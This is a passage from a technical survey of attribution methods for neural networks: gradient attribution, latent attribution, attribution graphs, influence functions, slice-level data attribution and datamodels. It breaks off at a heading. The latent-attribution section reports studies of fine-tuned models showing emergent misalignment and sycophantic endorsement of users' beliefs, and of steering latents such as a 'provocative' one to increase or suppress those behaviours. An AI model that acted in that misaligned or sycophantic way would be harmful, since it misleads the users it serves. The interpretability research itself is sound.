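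Edin and colleagues keep the gradient through the attention weights but modify it. Their method, GIM, deals with a form of redundancy inside a single head. Suppose that a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three tokens that carry the values 1, 1 and 0. Suppressing the score of either of the first two tokens shifts its weight to the other, so the output stays at 1. Only suppressing both changes it. The slope for each score is close to zero for the same reason. If $s_j$ is the weight on token $j$ and $g_j$ is the slope of the output with respect to that weight, the slope with respect to the token's attention score is

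$$s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k).$$

When the tokens that hold nearly all the weight have the same $g$, every term in the sum is either zero or tiny.

GIM computes this slope as if the softmax had spread its weight more evenly. The third token then has a noticeable weight, and its different value keeps the slope from vanishing. GIM also holds the normalisation divisor constant and halves the gradient of products. These two changes seem to account for most of the benefit. In one test, Edin and colleagues used the scores to pick out important input words and measured how much the model's answer depended on them. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on yes-or-no questions, the result fell from 0.72 to 0.49 without the constant divisor and to 0.47 without the halving, but stayed at 0.72 without the softmax change.

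The right score depends on the intervention. GIM gives credit to both redundant tokens on the assumption that an intervention would disturb them together. Edin and colleagues call this assumption naive and say it may fail for some inputs and interventions. If a researcher plans to suppress only one of the two tokens, the near-zero slope is correct.

### OpenAI's latent attribution

In work published by OpenAI in December 2025, Dupre la Tour and Mossing applied the ordinary first-order estimate to their dictionary of about 2 million latents to find those that lead a model to produce bad answers. Let $a_t$ be the activation vector at token $t$ of the prompt, $\bar a$ the average activation over many prompts and $d_i$ the direction of latent $i$. Their behaviour score is the loss $L$ on a completion (the model's response to the prompt), which is lower when the completion is more probable. With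 $g_t$ as the gradient of this loss, the estimated rise in loss from mean-ablating the latent is

$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar a)\cdot d_i\big).$$

They average this over the tokens of the prompt. A latent scores highly if it is unusually active and its activity makes the completion more likely. A gradient alone would also pick out latents that could cause the completion but are not active on the prompt.

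Many latents make any fluent response more likely, so the method compares two completions of the same prompt, one with the unwanted behaviour and one without it. Suppose a latent's activation is 3 above average, and each unit of activation lowers the loss of the bad completion by 0.20 and the loss of the good one by 0.15. The attributions are 0.60 and 0.45, a difference of 0.15. The activations are the same in both cases because the prompt is the same, so the difference comes entirely from the gradients. Averaging over many pairs reduces the influence of any particular prompt.

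The first case study used a model fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information. The model had also begun to misbehave on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. Dupre la Tour and Mossing used 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned completions to select the 100 latents with the largest attribution difference. Several of these latents had directions close to those of words such as "outrage", "fraudulent" and "immoral". The second study used 148 pairs of completions and a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it should not have.

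The researchers tested the latents by steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the model's activations, or subtracting it, while the model writes its answer. They steered the misaligned models away from the behaviour and separate, well-behaved models towards it, and GPT-5 graded the answers. For comparison, they also tested the 100 latents whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and a well-behaved one. In both studies, more of the latents chosen by attribution could change the behaviour, and their average effect was larger. The researchers did not find this surprising, since a latent can become more active without causing the behaviour. Attribution is also more practical because it needs only one model to select the latents.

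The same latent ranked first in both studies. It was also the strongest for steering in each, increasing misalignment by 53 per cent in the first and undesirable validation by 40 per cent in the second. The researchers named it the "provocative" latent because it responds to heated political argument and steering with it produces aggressive, extreme language.

These experiments are good evidence that attribution finds latents that can influence behaviour, but weaker evidence that the individual scores are accurate. This is because the formula estimates the effect of removing a latent's unusual activity, while steering can push the activation far beyond its normal level. Dupre la Tour and Mossing also warn that the estimate is poor if the gradient changes much between the actual activation and the average.

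Steering one latent at a time also does not measure joint effects. The 53 and 40 per cent figures are not shares of the behaviour, and adding up the effects of several latents would not predict the effect of steering them together. Some of the top 100 may be near-copies that occur together and produce the same change, while others may work only in combination. Testing this would require steering pairs or larger groups.

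OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* contains a hint that such dependence matters. It examines latents that became less active when a model was fine-tuned on bad advice. Adding some of them back individually made misaligned models behave well again, and the strongest reduced their misalignment score to below 1 per cent. Yet subtracting many of these latents from the original model did little to make it misaligned. OpenAI interprets this to mean that they protect against misalignment while other latents actively drive it. But steering one latent at a time cannot distinguish this explanation from redundancy, which would produce the same asymmetry because restoring any one latent would be enough, while removing one would change little.

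### Attribution graphs

A ranked list of features also leaves out how they affect one another. An attribution graph adds these links for a particular prompt. Its nodes are features active at some layer and token, and each edge is an estimate of how much one feature contributed to another in a later layer.

Edges are easiest to interpret if their contributions are additive. To achieve this, a researcher can hold the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values on the prompt. The MLP layers are still nonlinear, so the researcher replaces them with transcoders, networks that imitate a layer's output using a sparse set of latents. The direct path from one latent to the input of a later one then involves only fixed multiplications and additions. If a latent's input is 1.6, that might consist of 2.0 from one earlier latent, −1.0 from another and 0.6 from an error term.

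The error term is the part of the real activation that the latents fail to reproduce. Including it makes the sum exact, but it has no interpretation of its own and can account for much of the behaviour. When Jafari and colleagues removed the error terms of the residual-stream autoencoders in Pythia-70M, performance collapsed. Removing the error terms for the attention and MLP layers did less harm. Holding the attention weights constant also limits what a graph can explain, because the graph shows what information a head moved but not why the head attended to that token. If an intervention is large enough to change the attention weights, the edges may no longer predict its effect.

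In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) divide the weight matrices of a small language model (67 million parameters) into simple pieces called subcomponents, so they don't need substitute layers. They score each edge in their graphs by multiplying three numbers: the activation of the source subcomponent, the slope of the target with respect to that activation, and a measure of whether the source is needed on the given prompt. To isolate direct effects, they block the gradient through all other subcomponents.

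One of their examples shows that these edges can miss interactions between subcomponents. Given the text "< u , v", the model assigned a probability of 0.547 to a closing bracket. Ablating the two subcomponents with the largest direct attributions one at a time lowered this to 0.158 and 0.243, and ablating both lowered it to 0.046. The separate falls in probability add up to 0.693, more than the joint fall of 0.501, so the two look complementary. In log-probability, the separate falls add up to 2.05, less than the joint fall of 2.48, so they look redundant. Even the sign of the interaction therefore depends on the behaviour score, and a graph with one number per edge cannot record the interaction.

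Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that their gradients compress each nonlinear relationship into a single number that holds only near the prompt's actual activations, and that they underestimate effects that pass through saturated attention. Nobody could calculate the model's output from the graph alone, because it records how strongly one node influenced another but not the function that connects them. The main gaps are at the MLP neurons and attention heads, where many subcomponents can combine nonlinearly. For the MLPs, they roughly checked how often two subcomponents strongly affect the same neurons at the same time. Most pairs overlapped little, but a small number of subcomponents overlapped with nearly all the others.

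## Influence functions for training examples, groups and slices

Influence functions estimate the effect of retraining a model without some of its training data, using only the existing model. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s to measure how strongly a fitted model depends on individual observations. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to modern machine learning.

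### How one example affects the behaviour score

Training a model means finding the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $n$ examples. At the minimum, the gradients of the individual losses add up to zero. Increasing a parameter slightly would lower the loss on some examples and raise it on others, and these effects cancel out. Removing an example changes the sum of the gradients, so the minimum moves. The influence function estimates the resulting change in the parameters, then the effect of that change on the behaviour score.

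Heo and colleagues set out the derivation for a group $G$, which may contain a single example. Give each member of the group a small extra weight $\epsilon$ in the training loss:

$$\hat\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\ell_i(\theta) + \epsilon\sum_{i\in G}\ell_i(\theta)\right].$$

Setting $\epsilon = -1/n$ cancels the group's terms, which is equivalent to training without the group. The gradient of this objective is zero at its minimum for every small $\epsilon$. Differentiating that condition at $\epsilon = 0$ gives

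$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon} + \sum_{i\in G} g_i = 0,$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of example $i$'s loss. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Solving for the rate of change and taking a step of $-1/n$ gives the parameter shift:

$$\delta_G \approx \frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\sum_{i\in G} g_i .$$

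The inverse Hessian makes the shift large in directions where the loss is flat and small where it curves sharply. Koh and Liang think of this as resistance from the other training examples. If moving the parameters in some direction would hardly raise the losses on those examples, there is little resistance to a shift that way.

To get from the parameters to the behaviour score $f$, one uses the same first-order estimate as in attribution patching, with the parameter shift in place of the activation difference:

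$$f(\hat\theta_{-G}) - f(\hat\theta) \approx \nabla f^\top \delta_G = \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f^\top H^{-1}\sum_{i\in G} g_i .$$

Here $\hat\theta_{-G}$ stands for the parameters after retraining without the group.

For example, suppose a model has one parameter $\theta$ and predicts that number for every input. The training examples are 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the loss on each is half the squared error, so training sets $\theta$ to their mean, 3. The gradients are 2, 1, 0 and −3, and the Hessian is 1, so the estimated shift in $\theta$ from removing the 6 is $-3/4 = -0.75$. The actual shift is −1, because the mean of the other three is 2. The estimate is off because removing one of four examples is a large change, and with 4,000 examples the error would be negligible.

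Koh and Liang compared the estimates with real retraining for the 500 most influential training images in a simple handwritten-digit classifier, and the two matched closely. They also showed why the inverse Hessian matters. Without it, in a model that separates 1s from 7s, every training image of a 7 appeared to help with a test image of a 7, but many of them hurt because the model treated them as very different from the test image.

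The derivation assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped and that training reached its minimum. Neural networks meet neither condition, since the loss surface has many valleys and flat stretches and training usually stops early. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small constant to the diagonal of the Hessian so that it has an inverse. Damping also changes the influence estimates, and the researcher has to choose the constant.

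### Making the calculation feasible

The Hessian of a model with 8 billion parameters has $6.4\times10^{19}$ entries, so it is too large to store or invert. Koh and Liang instead solve for the single vector $s = H^{-1}\nabla f$ by repeatedly multiplying the Hessian by a vector, which software can do without writing out the matrix. Each example's score is then $s\cdot g_i/n$. This takes one solve per behaviour score and one gradient per training example, but the solve is still slow for a large network.

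EK-FAC makes the curvature matrix easier to invert by assuming it has a simple structure. It treats the layers as independent, ignoring all curvature between them, and, as Heo and colleagues explain, builds each layer's curvature from two small matrices. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other describes how the gradients at its outputs vary together. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full matrix would have about 280 trillion entries, while the two small ones have about 34 million between them. EK-FAC then uses measurements from the training data to correct the amount of curvature along each axis that these matrices define. The method still needs a gradient for every training example it scores.

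Those gradients take up a lot of storage, because each has one entry for every model parameter. *TRAK* (2023) shortens them with random projections, which replace a gradient with a much smaller set of random weighted sums of its entries. The dot product of two shortened gradients is close to that of the originals, a property that *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* also relies on. With 2,048 sums, the typical error is about 2 per cent of the product of the two original gradients' magnitudes. That is small compared with the similarity between closely related examples, but it can hide the weak similarities found across most of a large dataset. TRAK also needs a handful of trained models instead of one, though earlier methods of similar accuracy needed thousands.

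MAGIC differentiates through the training run. Each training update is a formula involving the current parameters and the weights of the examples in a batch, so the chain rule can run backwards through the updates as it does through a network's layers. This gives the exact slope of the behaviour score with respect to every example's weight, without an inverse Hessian or the assumption that training reached a minimum. However, each behaviour score requires a backward sweep through the whole run, with the intermediate states either saved or recomputed. The slopes apply only to that run, with its particular data order and starting point, and they are useful only if training responds smoothly to small changes in the example weights.

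### Groups as plain sums

The influence formula depends on the group only through $\sum_{i\in G} g_i$, so a group's influence is the sum of its members' influences. A researcher can therefore score each example once and then score any group by addition. Group influence is still a sum even with more accurate estimates of the slopes, such as those from MAGIC.

Removing a large group may change the parameters too much for a linear estimate to be accurate. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*. They trained linear classifiers on five datasets and built 1,700 groups for each, with each group containing 0.25 to 25 per cent of the training examples. To make the test hard, they mostly grouped similar examples, such as those that shared a feature, belonged to one cluster or strongly influenced the same test example. They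 then retrained without each group. The summed influences were often far from the actual effects and usually too small, but they ranked the groups well, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99.

The four-number example shows how both can be true. Summing the estimates for 3 and 6 gives a shift in the mean of −0.75, but removing both numbers actually shifts it by −1.5. In this model, the actual shift from removing $k$ of $n$ examples is always $n/(n-k)$ times the estimate. The estimates for groups of the same size are therefore all off by the same factor, so they still rank those groups correctly.

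Near-duplicates can make the error much larger. Suppose the training set is ten copies of the number 1, and a penalty of $\theta^2/2$ pulls the parameter towards 0. Minimising the sum of the ten losses and the penalty gives $\theta = 10/11$, or about 0.91. Removing one copy lowers $\theta$ by 0.0091, close to the 0.0083 that the influence function predicts. Removing all ten lowers it by 0.91, but the sum of the influences is only 0.083, one eleventh of the true effect. The sum is too small because the remaining copies hold $\theta$ near 1 when one is removed, and the formula still includes that effect when all ten are removed.

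Koh and colleagues found that recomputing the Hessian without the group removes most of the error. This gives the exact answer in both of these examples, but it requires inverting a new Hessian for every group. They also constructed cases where the sums rank groups incorrectly, so the high correlations depend on properties of real datasets that they could not fully explain.

They used the sums in two applications. In a dataset of chemicals and diseases labelled by automatic rules, a rule's influence depended on how many examples it labelled, not on its average accuracy. In a language dataset written by crowdworkers, a worker's influence had no correlation with the number of examples they wrote. Paying per example would therefore have matched influence in the first dataset but not in the second.

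Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, tried to correct the estimated parameter shift without computing a new inverse. They rescaled it to allow for the fraction $p$ of the training data in the group, then added a second-order term proportional to $p/(1-p)$ and to the difference between the group's average curvature and that of the whole training set. This term is therefore small for random groups, unless they are large, and matters more for groups of similar examples. When half the training data was removed from a linear classifier of handwritten digits, the new estimates' correlation with the retraining results was more than 55 per cent higher than that of the first-order estimates. But for a small neural network, both estimates were too low and neither correlated significantly with the retraining results.

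### Adding an interaction between examples

Heo and colleagues (May 2026) keep the first-order parameter shift and instead improve the estimate of how the behaviour score responds to it. Let $u_i = H^{-1}g_i$, so that example $i$'s removal shifts the parameters by $u_i/n$, and let $H_f$ be the Hessian of the behaviour score. Their estimator is

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in G}\nabla f^\top u_i}_{\text{sum of influences}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{2n^2}\sum_{i,j\in G}\kappa_{ij}}_{\text{interaction term}}, \qquad \kappa_{ij} = u_i^\top H_f\, u_j .$$

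The number $\kappa_{ij}$ compares two examples' parameter shifts and gives more weight to directions in which the behaviour score curves sharply. Near-duplicates shift the parameters in nearly the same direction, so their $\kappa$ is usually large and positive. Examples that push in opposite directions usually have a negative $\kappa$. Only pairs of different examples represent interactions. The sum also pairs each example with itself, which corrects that example's individual effect.

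Suppose the behaviour score is a loss that changes by $f(\delta) = -2\delta + \delta^2$ when a parameter shifts by $\delta$. Removing each of several harmful, near-duplicate examples shifts the parameter by 0.5. The slope at $\delta = 0$ is −2, so each example has an influence of −1.

| Near-duplicates removed | Total shift $\delta$ | Sum of influences | Second-order estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.75 |
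| 2 | 1.0 | −2 | −1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | −3 | −0.75 |
| 4 | 2.0 | −4 | 0 |

For two examples, the first-order sum predicts a fall of 2 and the second-order estimate a fall of 1. The correction of +1 consists of 0.25 for each example alone and 0.5 for the pair. The first-order benefit grows in proportion to the group's size, but the correction grows with the square of that size. By the third removal, the parameter has gone past its best value, and removing more examples makes things worse.

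Adding useful near-duplicates that each shift the parameter by 0.5 would give the same table, so the sum also overstates the value of adding more of the same data. It understates the harm of removing useful duplicates. If two removals each shift the parameter by −0.5, the sum predicts that the loss will rise by 2, but it actually rises by 3.

In a two-class linear classifier, $\kappa$ is the product of the two examples' prediction errors, multiplied by a measure of how similar their inputs are. If the model gives two similar images a 0.8 probability of belonging to class 1 and both do, the errors are −0.2 and −0.2, and their product is +0.04. If one belongs to the other class, its error is 0.8 and the product is −0.16. This is why similar examples are redundant when they share a label and complementary when they don't.

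### Retraining tests and data selection

Heo and colleagues compared their estimator with retraining for six combinations of dataset and model, from a linear classifier to ResNet-9, a small image network. For each combination they used 50 groups, each made up of a random training example and its nearest neighbours according to the model's outputs, usually 400 examples in all. The new estimator had the highest rank correlation with the retraining results in all six, exceeding that of the plain sum by as much as 0.67. The plain sum did well on handwritten digits but had almost no correlation in some of the harder cases. TRAK scores, added up within each group, did about as well as the plain sum. The correction by Basu and colleagues gave unstable results, and adding it to the new estimator either made little difference or lowered the correlation substantially.

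These groups were designed to contain similar examples, so the gains are probably larger than they would be for random groups. Rank correlation also does not test whether the predicted effects are the right size. The estimator can't correct the error in the ten-copies example, because that error is in the parameter shift, which Heo and colleagues do not change.

They also used the estimator to choose training data greedily, picking one example at a time and penalising each remaining candidate for its $\kappa$ with the examples already selected. In a test on handwritten digits, choosing the images with the highest individual influences gave a selection dominated by a few digits, and a model trained on it did worse than one trained on a random selection. With the interaction term, the selection was about as varied as a random one and the resulting model was better.

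The largest test involved fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. For each of seven tasks, every method selected 13,534 examples from a pool of about 270,000 sets of instructions and answers. The table gives the scores after fine-tuning, including a separate result for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| How the examples were chosen | Average of seven tasks | GSM8K |
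|---|---|---|
| Influence with interaction term | 66.85 | 52.69 |
| Random choice | 63.00 | 46.75 |
| Similar text embeddings (NV-Embed) | 61.82 | 57.97 |
| Similar gradients (LESS) | 61.17 | 41.83 |
| Similar internal activations (RDS+) | 61.09 | 58.44 |
| Additive influence | 57.31 | 19.35 |

Adding the interaction term moved selection from worse than random choice to better. It also took little extra compute, since selection took 0.07 GPU-hours per task once the gradients were available. But about two thirds of the gap between additive influence and random choice comes from GSM8K alone, so the average exaggerates how badly additive selection does on a typical task.

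GSM8K is also the clearest exception to the new method's success, since two methods that simply look for similar text did better. Heo and colleagues suggest that a model needs near-identical examples there because the problems are so uniform. Their method also came slightly behind two others on ECQA, a test of common sense. They acknowledge that greedy selection is not guaranteed to find the best set and that errors in the approximate Hessian carry over into their scores. Nobody retrained the 8-billion-parameter model without particular groups to check the estimates, so this test shows that the scores are useful for selection but not that they are accurate.

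*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* discounts duplicates in another way. It scores a set of examples by how much more uncertain the model's answer would be without them. Its practical version builds the set one example at a time, and a near-duplicate of an earlier choice gets a low score because it removes little of the remaining uncertainty. These scores have no sign, so they do not separate examples that help from examples that hurt. They also do not depend on the examples' labels, which affect the sign of $\kappa$.

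### From documents to slices

A language model's pretraining data contains so many documents that a ranked list of them is hard to interpret, and each document's score is noisy. Averaging the scores over a slice helps with both problems. If the errors are independent, the average of 10,000 scores has one hundredth of the error of a single score, but averaging doesn't reduce errors that all the documents share.

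In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to OLMo3-7B, a language model with a public training set. They wanted to know whether social reasoning depends on different training data from scientific reasoning. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes social reasoning as the ability to interpret people's beliefs, emotions, intentions and everyday moral choices.

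They first removed duplicates, which left about 1.26 billion documents. Automatic classifiers then assigned 87 per cent of these to one of 24 topics, such as literature or software development, and one of 24 formats, such as documentation or a question-and-answer forum. The other 13 per cent, mainly code, mathematics and reference works, did not fit the categories. Each of the 576 combinations of topic and format is a bin. They sampled up to 10,000 documents from each bin, or 5.68 million in total.

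For each sampled document, they compared a random projection of its gradient with the gradients for the questions in a benchmark. A positive score means that training on the document should make the model better at those questions. They averaged the scores over the questions and over the documents in each bin, then converted the averages into z-scores, the number of standard deviations each bin lies above or below the average bin. The document gradients came from the base model and the question gradients from a version fine-tuned to follow instructions, so using the scores also means assuming that fine-tuning did not change the relevant gradients too much.

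Matlin and colleagues chose four benchmarks that they could contrast, because a single benchmark would mostly identify documents that help with multiple-choice questions in general. SocialIQA tests social reasoning, and ARC-Challenge tests scientific reasoning. Two parts of the exam collection MMLU test knowledge of the social sciences and of science and technology. Subtracting one benchmark's z-scores from another's removes much of what the two have in common.

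SocialIQA's scores across the 576 bins correlated only weakly with those of the other three benchmarks (0.06, 0.09 and 0.22), which correlated with one another at 0.76 to 0.86 (a caption in the paper gives the lower end as 0.53). The other three depended most on documentation, while SocialIQA depended more on customer support, forums and literature. Topic differences between social and scientific benchmarks were larger for reasoning (a maximum gap of 0.91) than for knowledge (0.63).

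One outlying bin has a large effect on these results. Documents that the classifiers labelled as both literature and customer support had a z-score of +16.00 for SocialIQA, −1.92 for ARC-Challenge, −5.75 for MMLU's science questions and −7.31 for its social science questions. With 576 bins, a z-score of 16 means that this bin alone accounts for about 44 per cent of the variance in SocialIQA's scores. Without it, the three low correlations would rise to roughly 0.35 to 0.37. They would still be well below the other correlations, so SocialIQA would remain distinct, but less so.

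The contrast between reasoning and knowledge is less robust. The gap of 0.91 is for literature. If it is a plain average over the 24 formats, the customer-support bin alone accounts for about 0.75 of it. The next largest gap for the reasoning benchmarks is 0.67, for travel and tourism, only slightly more than the 0.63 for the knowledge benchmarks.

### Checking the slices by unlearning

Retraining a 7-billion-parameter model without each slice would take too much compute. Matlin and colleagues instead used machine unlearning, which is further training designed to make a model forget chosen documents while preserving its other abilities. For each topic, they applied unlearning to the base model using the documents with the highest influence on a benchmark, and compared the result with unlearning the same number of random documents from that topic. The paper's method section gives the size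 of each set as 2,000 documents, but its results refer to a top-200 selection.

They repeated this for 24 topics and three random seeds, which gives 72 pairs per benchmark. The study's project page, *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (2026), lists how much more accuracy the model lost when it forgot the influential documents:

| Benchmark | Median extra loss (percentage points) | 95% interval |
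|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | +1.60 | +1.3 to +2.2 |
| MMLU science and technology | +0.20 | −0.03 to +0.55 |
| MMLU social sciences | +0.17 | −0.18 to +0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

These results are partial support at best. The method worked for one benchmark out of four, SocialIQA, where the result is clear but small. The two MMLU results are weak or indistinguishable from zero, and for ARC-Challenge the random documents mattered slightly more.

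The comparison is also narrower than the map of bins, because both sets of documents come from the same topic. A difference between them shows that the scores can find important documents within a topic. It is weaker evidence that literature matters more to social reasoning than travel writing does, since testing that would require comparing the damage between topics. Making a model forget documents also differs from never training it on them, because the extra training can disturb related abilities. Matlin and colleagues have completed the analysis for only one model and training set, and they are extending it to two others.

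### What a slice's score hides

Slices with the same average influence can contain very different documents. Four documents with influences of 1, 1, 1 and 1 have the same average as four with influences of 10, −2, −2 and −2. In the second slice, only one document helps, and removing the other three would improve the model. Averaging over questions can also hide differences. The bin of literary customer support had a negative average score for ARC-Challenge, yet it most favoured the questions the model answered correctly over those it got wrong.

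Averages also leave out the size of a slice. In the OLMo3 data, the largest bin is more than 100,000 times the size of the smallest. A bin of 1,000 documents with an average influence of 5 has a total of 5,000, while a bin of 10 million documents with an average of 0.01 has a total of 100,000. The average is more useful for deciding what kind of document to collect next, and the total for estimating the effect of removing the whole bin. But the total is an extrapolation from infinitesimal changes and is least reliable for the largest bins.

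Neither number includes interactions, so the total can be far too low for a bin of near-copies, as it was for the ten copies of the number 1. Removing exact duplicates doesn't solve this, because a model can learn the same thing from different documents, and even from different slices.

Heo and colleagues' formula could in principle supply the missing term. The parameter shift for a slice is the sum of the shifts for its documents, so one can calculate $\kappa$ for two slices just as for two examples. But the shifts would still be first-order estimates, which may be the main source of error for slices this large. One could instead train models on many different combinations of slices and fit a datamodel to the results.

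## Estimating all contributions together by regression

Regression estimates the contributions of all units from one shared set of trials. A researcher draws many random subsets of the units, measures the behaviour score for each, and fits a simple formula that predicts the score from which units are present. Researchers call this formula a surrogate because it stands in for the subset function $v(S)$ on untested subsets. If the units are training data, they call it a datamodel.

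### From random subsets to coefficients

Suppose there are $n$ units and $m$ trials. In each trial the researcher includes every unit with some probability $p$, independently of the others. With $p = 0.5$, this amounts to tossing a coin for each unit. The results form a table called the design matrix, with a row for each trial and a column for each unit. Its entry $z_{ki}$ is 1 if unit $i$ was present in trial $k$ and 0 if it was absent. If $y_k$ is the behaviour score in trial $k$, least squares chooses the coefficients that minimise the mean squared error:

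$$E(\theta) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\Big(y_k - \theta_0 - \sum_{i=1}^{n}\theta_i z_{ki}\Big)^2 .$$

The coefficient $\theta_i$ is the estimated contribution of unit $i$.

Regression uses every trial to estimate every unit's effect, so it gives more precise estimates from the same number of noisy measurements. Suppose there are 100 units with additive effects, a budget of 2,000 trials, and random error with a standard deviation of 1 in each measurement. Removing one unit at a time leaves 20 trials per unit, so each estimated effect has a typical error of at least 0.22. In the regression, each unit is present in about 1,000 trials and absent from about 1,000, and the typical error falls to about 0.045. This matters most for training data, because two training runs on the same data produce slightly different models. Ablating units in a finished network usually involves no such noise, but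 random subsets still show how a unit behaves when various others are missing.

The three-unit example, $v = 6(a+b-ab)+4ac$, is small enough that we can fit the regression to all eight subsets. Each unit's coefficient is then the average score with the unit minus the average score without it. For $a$, this is $8 - 3 = 5$. The coefficients of $b$ and $c$ are 3 and 2, and the intercept $\theta_0$ is 0.5.

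| Units present | True score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.5 |
| a | 6 | 5.5 |
| b | 6 | 3.5 |
| c | 0 | 2.5 |
| a, b | 6 | 8.5 |
| a, c | 10 | 7.5 |
| b, c | 6 | 5.5 |
| a, b, c | 10 | 10.5 |

The fit explains about 75 per cent of the variance in the scores ($R^2 \approx 0.75$). Like integrated gradients, it splits each pairwise interaction equally here, so the three scores are the same. It therefore also predicts a loss of 8 for removing $a$ and $b$ together, but the true loss is 10.

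### Penalties

Least squares can't determine the coefficients if there are more units than trials. Infinitely many sets of coefficients then match the measured scores perfectly, and most of them predict new subsets badly. Even with somewhat more trials than units, the coefficients may fit the noise in the trials. The usual remedy is to penalize large coefficients, excluding the intercept.

| Method | Quantity to minimise |
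|---|---|
| Least squares | $E(\theta)$ |
| Ridge | $E(\theta) + \lambda\sum_i\theta_i^2$ |
| Lasso | $E(\theta) + \lambda\sum_i\lvert\theta_i\rvert$ |
| Elastic net | $E(\theta) + \lambda_1\sum_i\lvert\theta_i\rvert + \lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2$ |

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Ridge shrinks the coefficients but rarely makes any exactly zero, because its penalty is almost flat near zero. The lasso's penalty is equally steep however small the coefficient is, so a unit gets a coefficient of exactly zero if including it would reduce the error too little to offset the penalty. The elastic net combines the two penalties, which helps when units tend to occur together, a problem discussed in the next section.

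Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, work out what ridge and lasso do when inclusion is independent and trials are unlimited. Ridge multiplies every coefficient by the same factor, $1/(1+\lambda/(p(1-p)))$. The lasso moves every coefficient towards zero by the same amount, $\lambda/(2p(1-p))$, and stops at zero. In the three-unit example with $p=0.5$, this gives:

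| Method | a | b | c | Predicted loss without a and b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 5 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Ridge, $\lambda = 0.25$ | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Lasso, $\lambda = 1.25$ | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Elastic net, $\lambda_1 = 0.5$, $\lambda_2 = 0.25$ | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 |

The penalties only make the estimates worse here, because the data cover every subset without noise. They bias the estimates towards zero, and the lasso drops $c$ even though $c$ matters. With few or noisy trials, penalties can reduce the overall error despite this bias, because they make the coefficients depend less on which trials were drawn. To choose the penalty strength $\lambda$, a researcher sets some trials aside, fits the others with several values of $\lambda$, and keeps the value that best predicts the trials set aside. Cross-validation repeats this with a different portion set aside each time.

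### Finding a few active units among many

The lasso can work with far fewer trials than units if only a few units have any effect. Suppose that one unit among 1,024 raises the score from 0 to 1 and the others do nothing. In each trial, a random half of the units is present. The active unit's presence matches the score in every trial, while any other unit's presence matches the score in a given trial with probability one half. After 10 trials, about one other unit will still match every score by chance. After 20 trials, the expected number is about 0.001. Finding the active unit by removing units one at a time could take 1,024 trials.

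Doubling the number of units adds one trial, so the number of trials grows with $\log n$. With $s$ active units there are far more possible sets to tell apart, so the number of trials grows roughly as $s\log n$, or more precisely $s\log(n/s)$. For 50 active units among 11.4 million, $s\log(n/s)$ is about 617.

That rate only describes how the number grows, and the actual number can be several times larger. Noise raises it, and so do interactions, which act like noise because the additive formula cannot represent them. The design matrix also has to give small groups of units clearly different patterns of presence, which random inclusion makes very likely. The effects themselves have to be sparse too, and a sparse answer from the lasso is not evidence that they are, because the lasso will return one even when thousands of units each contribute a little.

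### Datamodels

In *Datamodels* (2022), Ilyas, Park and colleagues introduced this approach for training data. Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. They trained 300,000 image classifiers from scratch, each on a random half of the images. The behaviour score for a test image was its margin, the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class.

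Training 300,000 networks was possible because they were small. Each took 17 seconds to train on one GPU, and a machine with eight GPUs could train 40,000 a day. Each network gave a margin for every test image, so the same networks could be used for all 10,000 regressions. Ilyas and colleagues fitted each regression with the lasso and chose $\lambda$ for each test image using a validation set of trained networks. They trained about four million networks in total, including those for other subset sizes and a dataset of satellite images.

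Without the penalty, a fit to all 300,000 networks predicted new subsets less accurately than a fit with the best $\lambda$ to only 10,000 networks, even though the second fit had five times as many units as trials.

To test the datamodels, the researchers drew new random halves of the training data, trained 100 networks on each, and averaged their margins. The correlation between predicted and average margins was above 0.99. It pools all the test images, so it partly reflects differences in how easy the images are to classify. Averaging over 100 networks also removes most of the noise from training. But the researchers report a strong linear relationship for individual images too.

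Removing chosen images from the full training set is a harder test of the datamodels, because the subsets no longer resemble the random halves used for fitting. Ilyas and colleagues removed groups of 10 to 1,280 images, selected in five ways, and retrained. The predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.96. They also used the datamodels to look for the smallest group whose removal would make the classifier misclassify a given test image. For a fifth of the test images, they estimated that removing fewer than 40 training images would be enough, while the best alternative method gave an estimate of more than 600. When they retrained without the selected group for each of 300 test images, the predicted mistake occurred in over 90 per cent of cases.

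Their subsets all had the same size, which differs slightly from independent inclusion. If exactly half of the $n$ units are present in every trial, adding 1 to every coefficient and lowering the intercept by $n/2$ leaves every prediction unchanged. The trials therefore determine the differences between coefficients but not their overall level, which depends on the penalty. Independent inclusion avoids this ambiguity because the number of units present varies.

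### COAR

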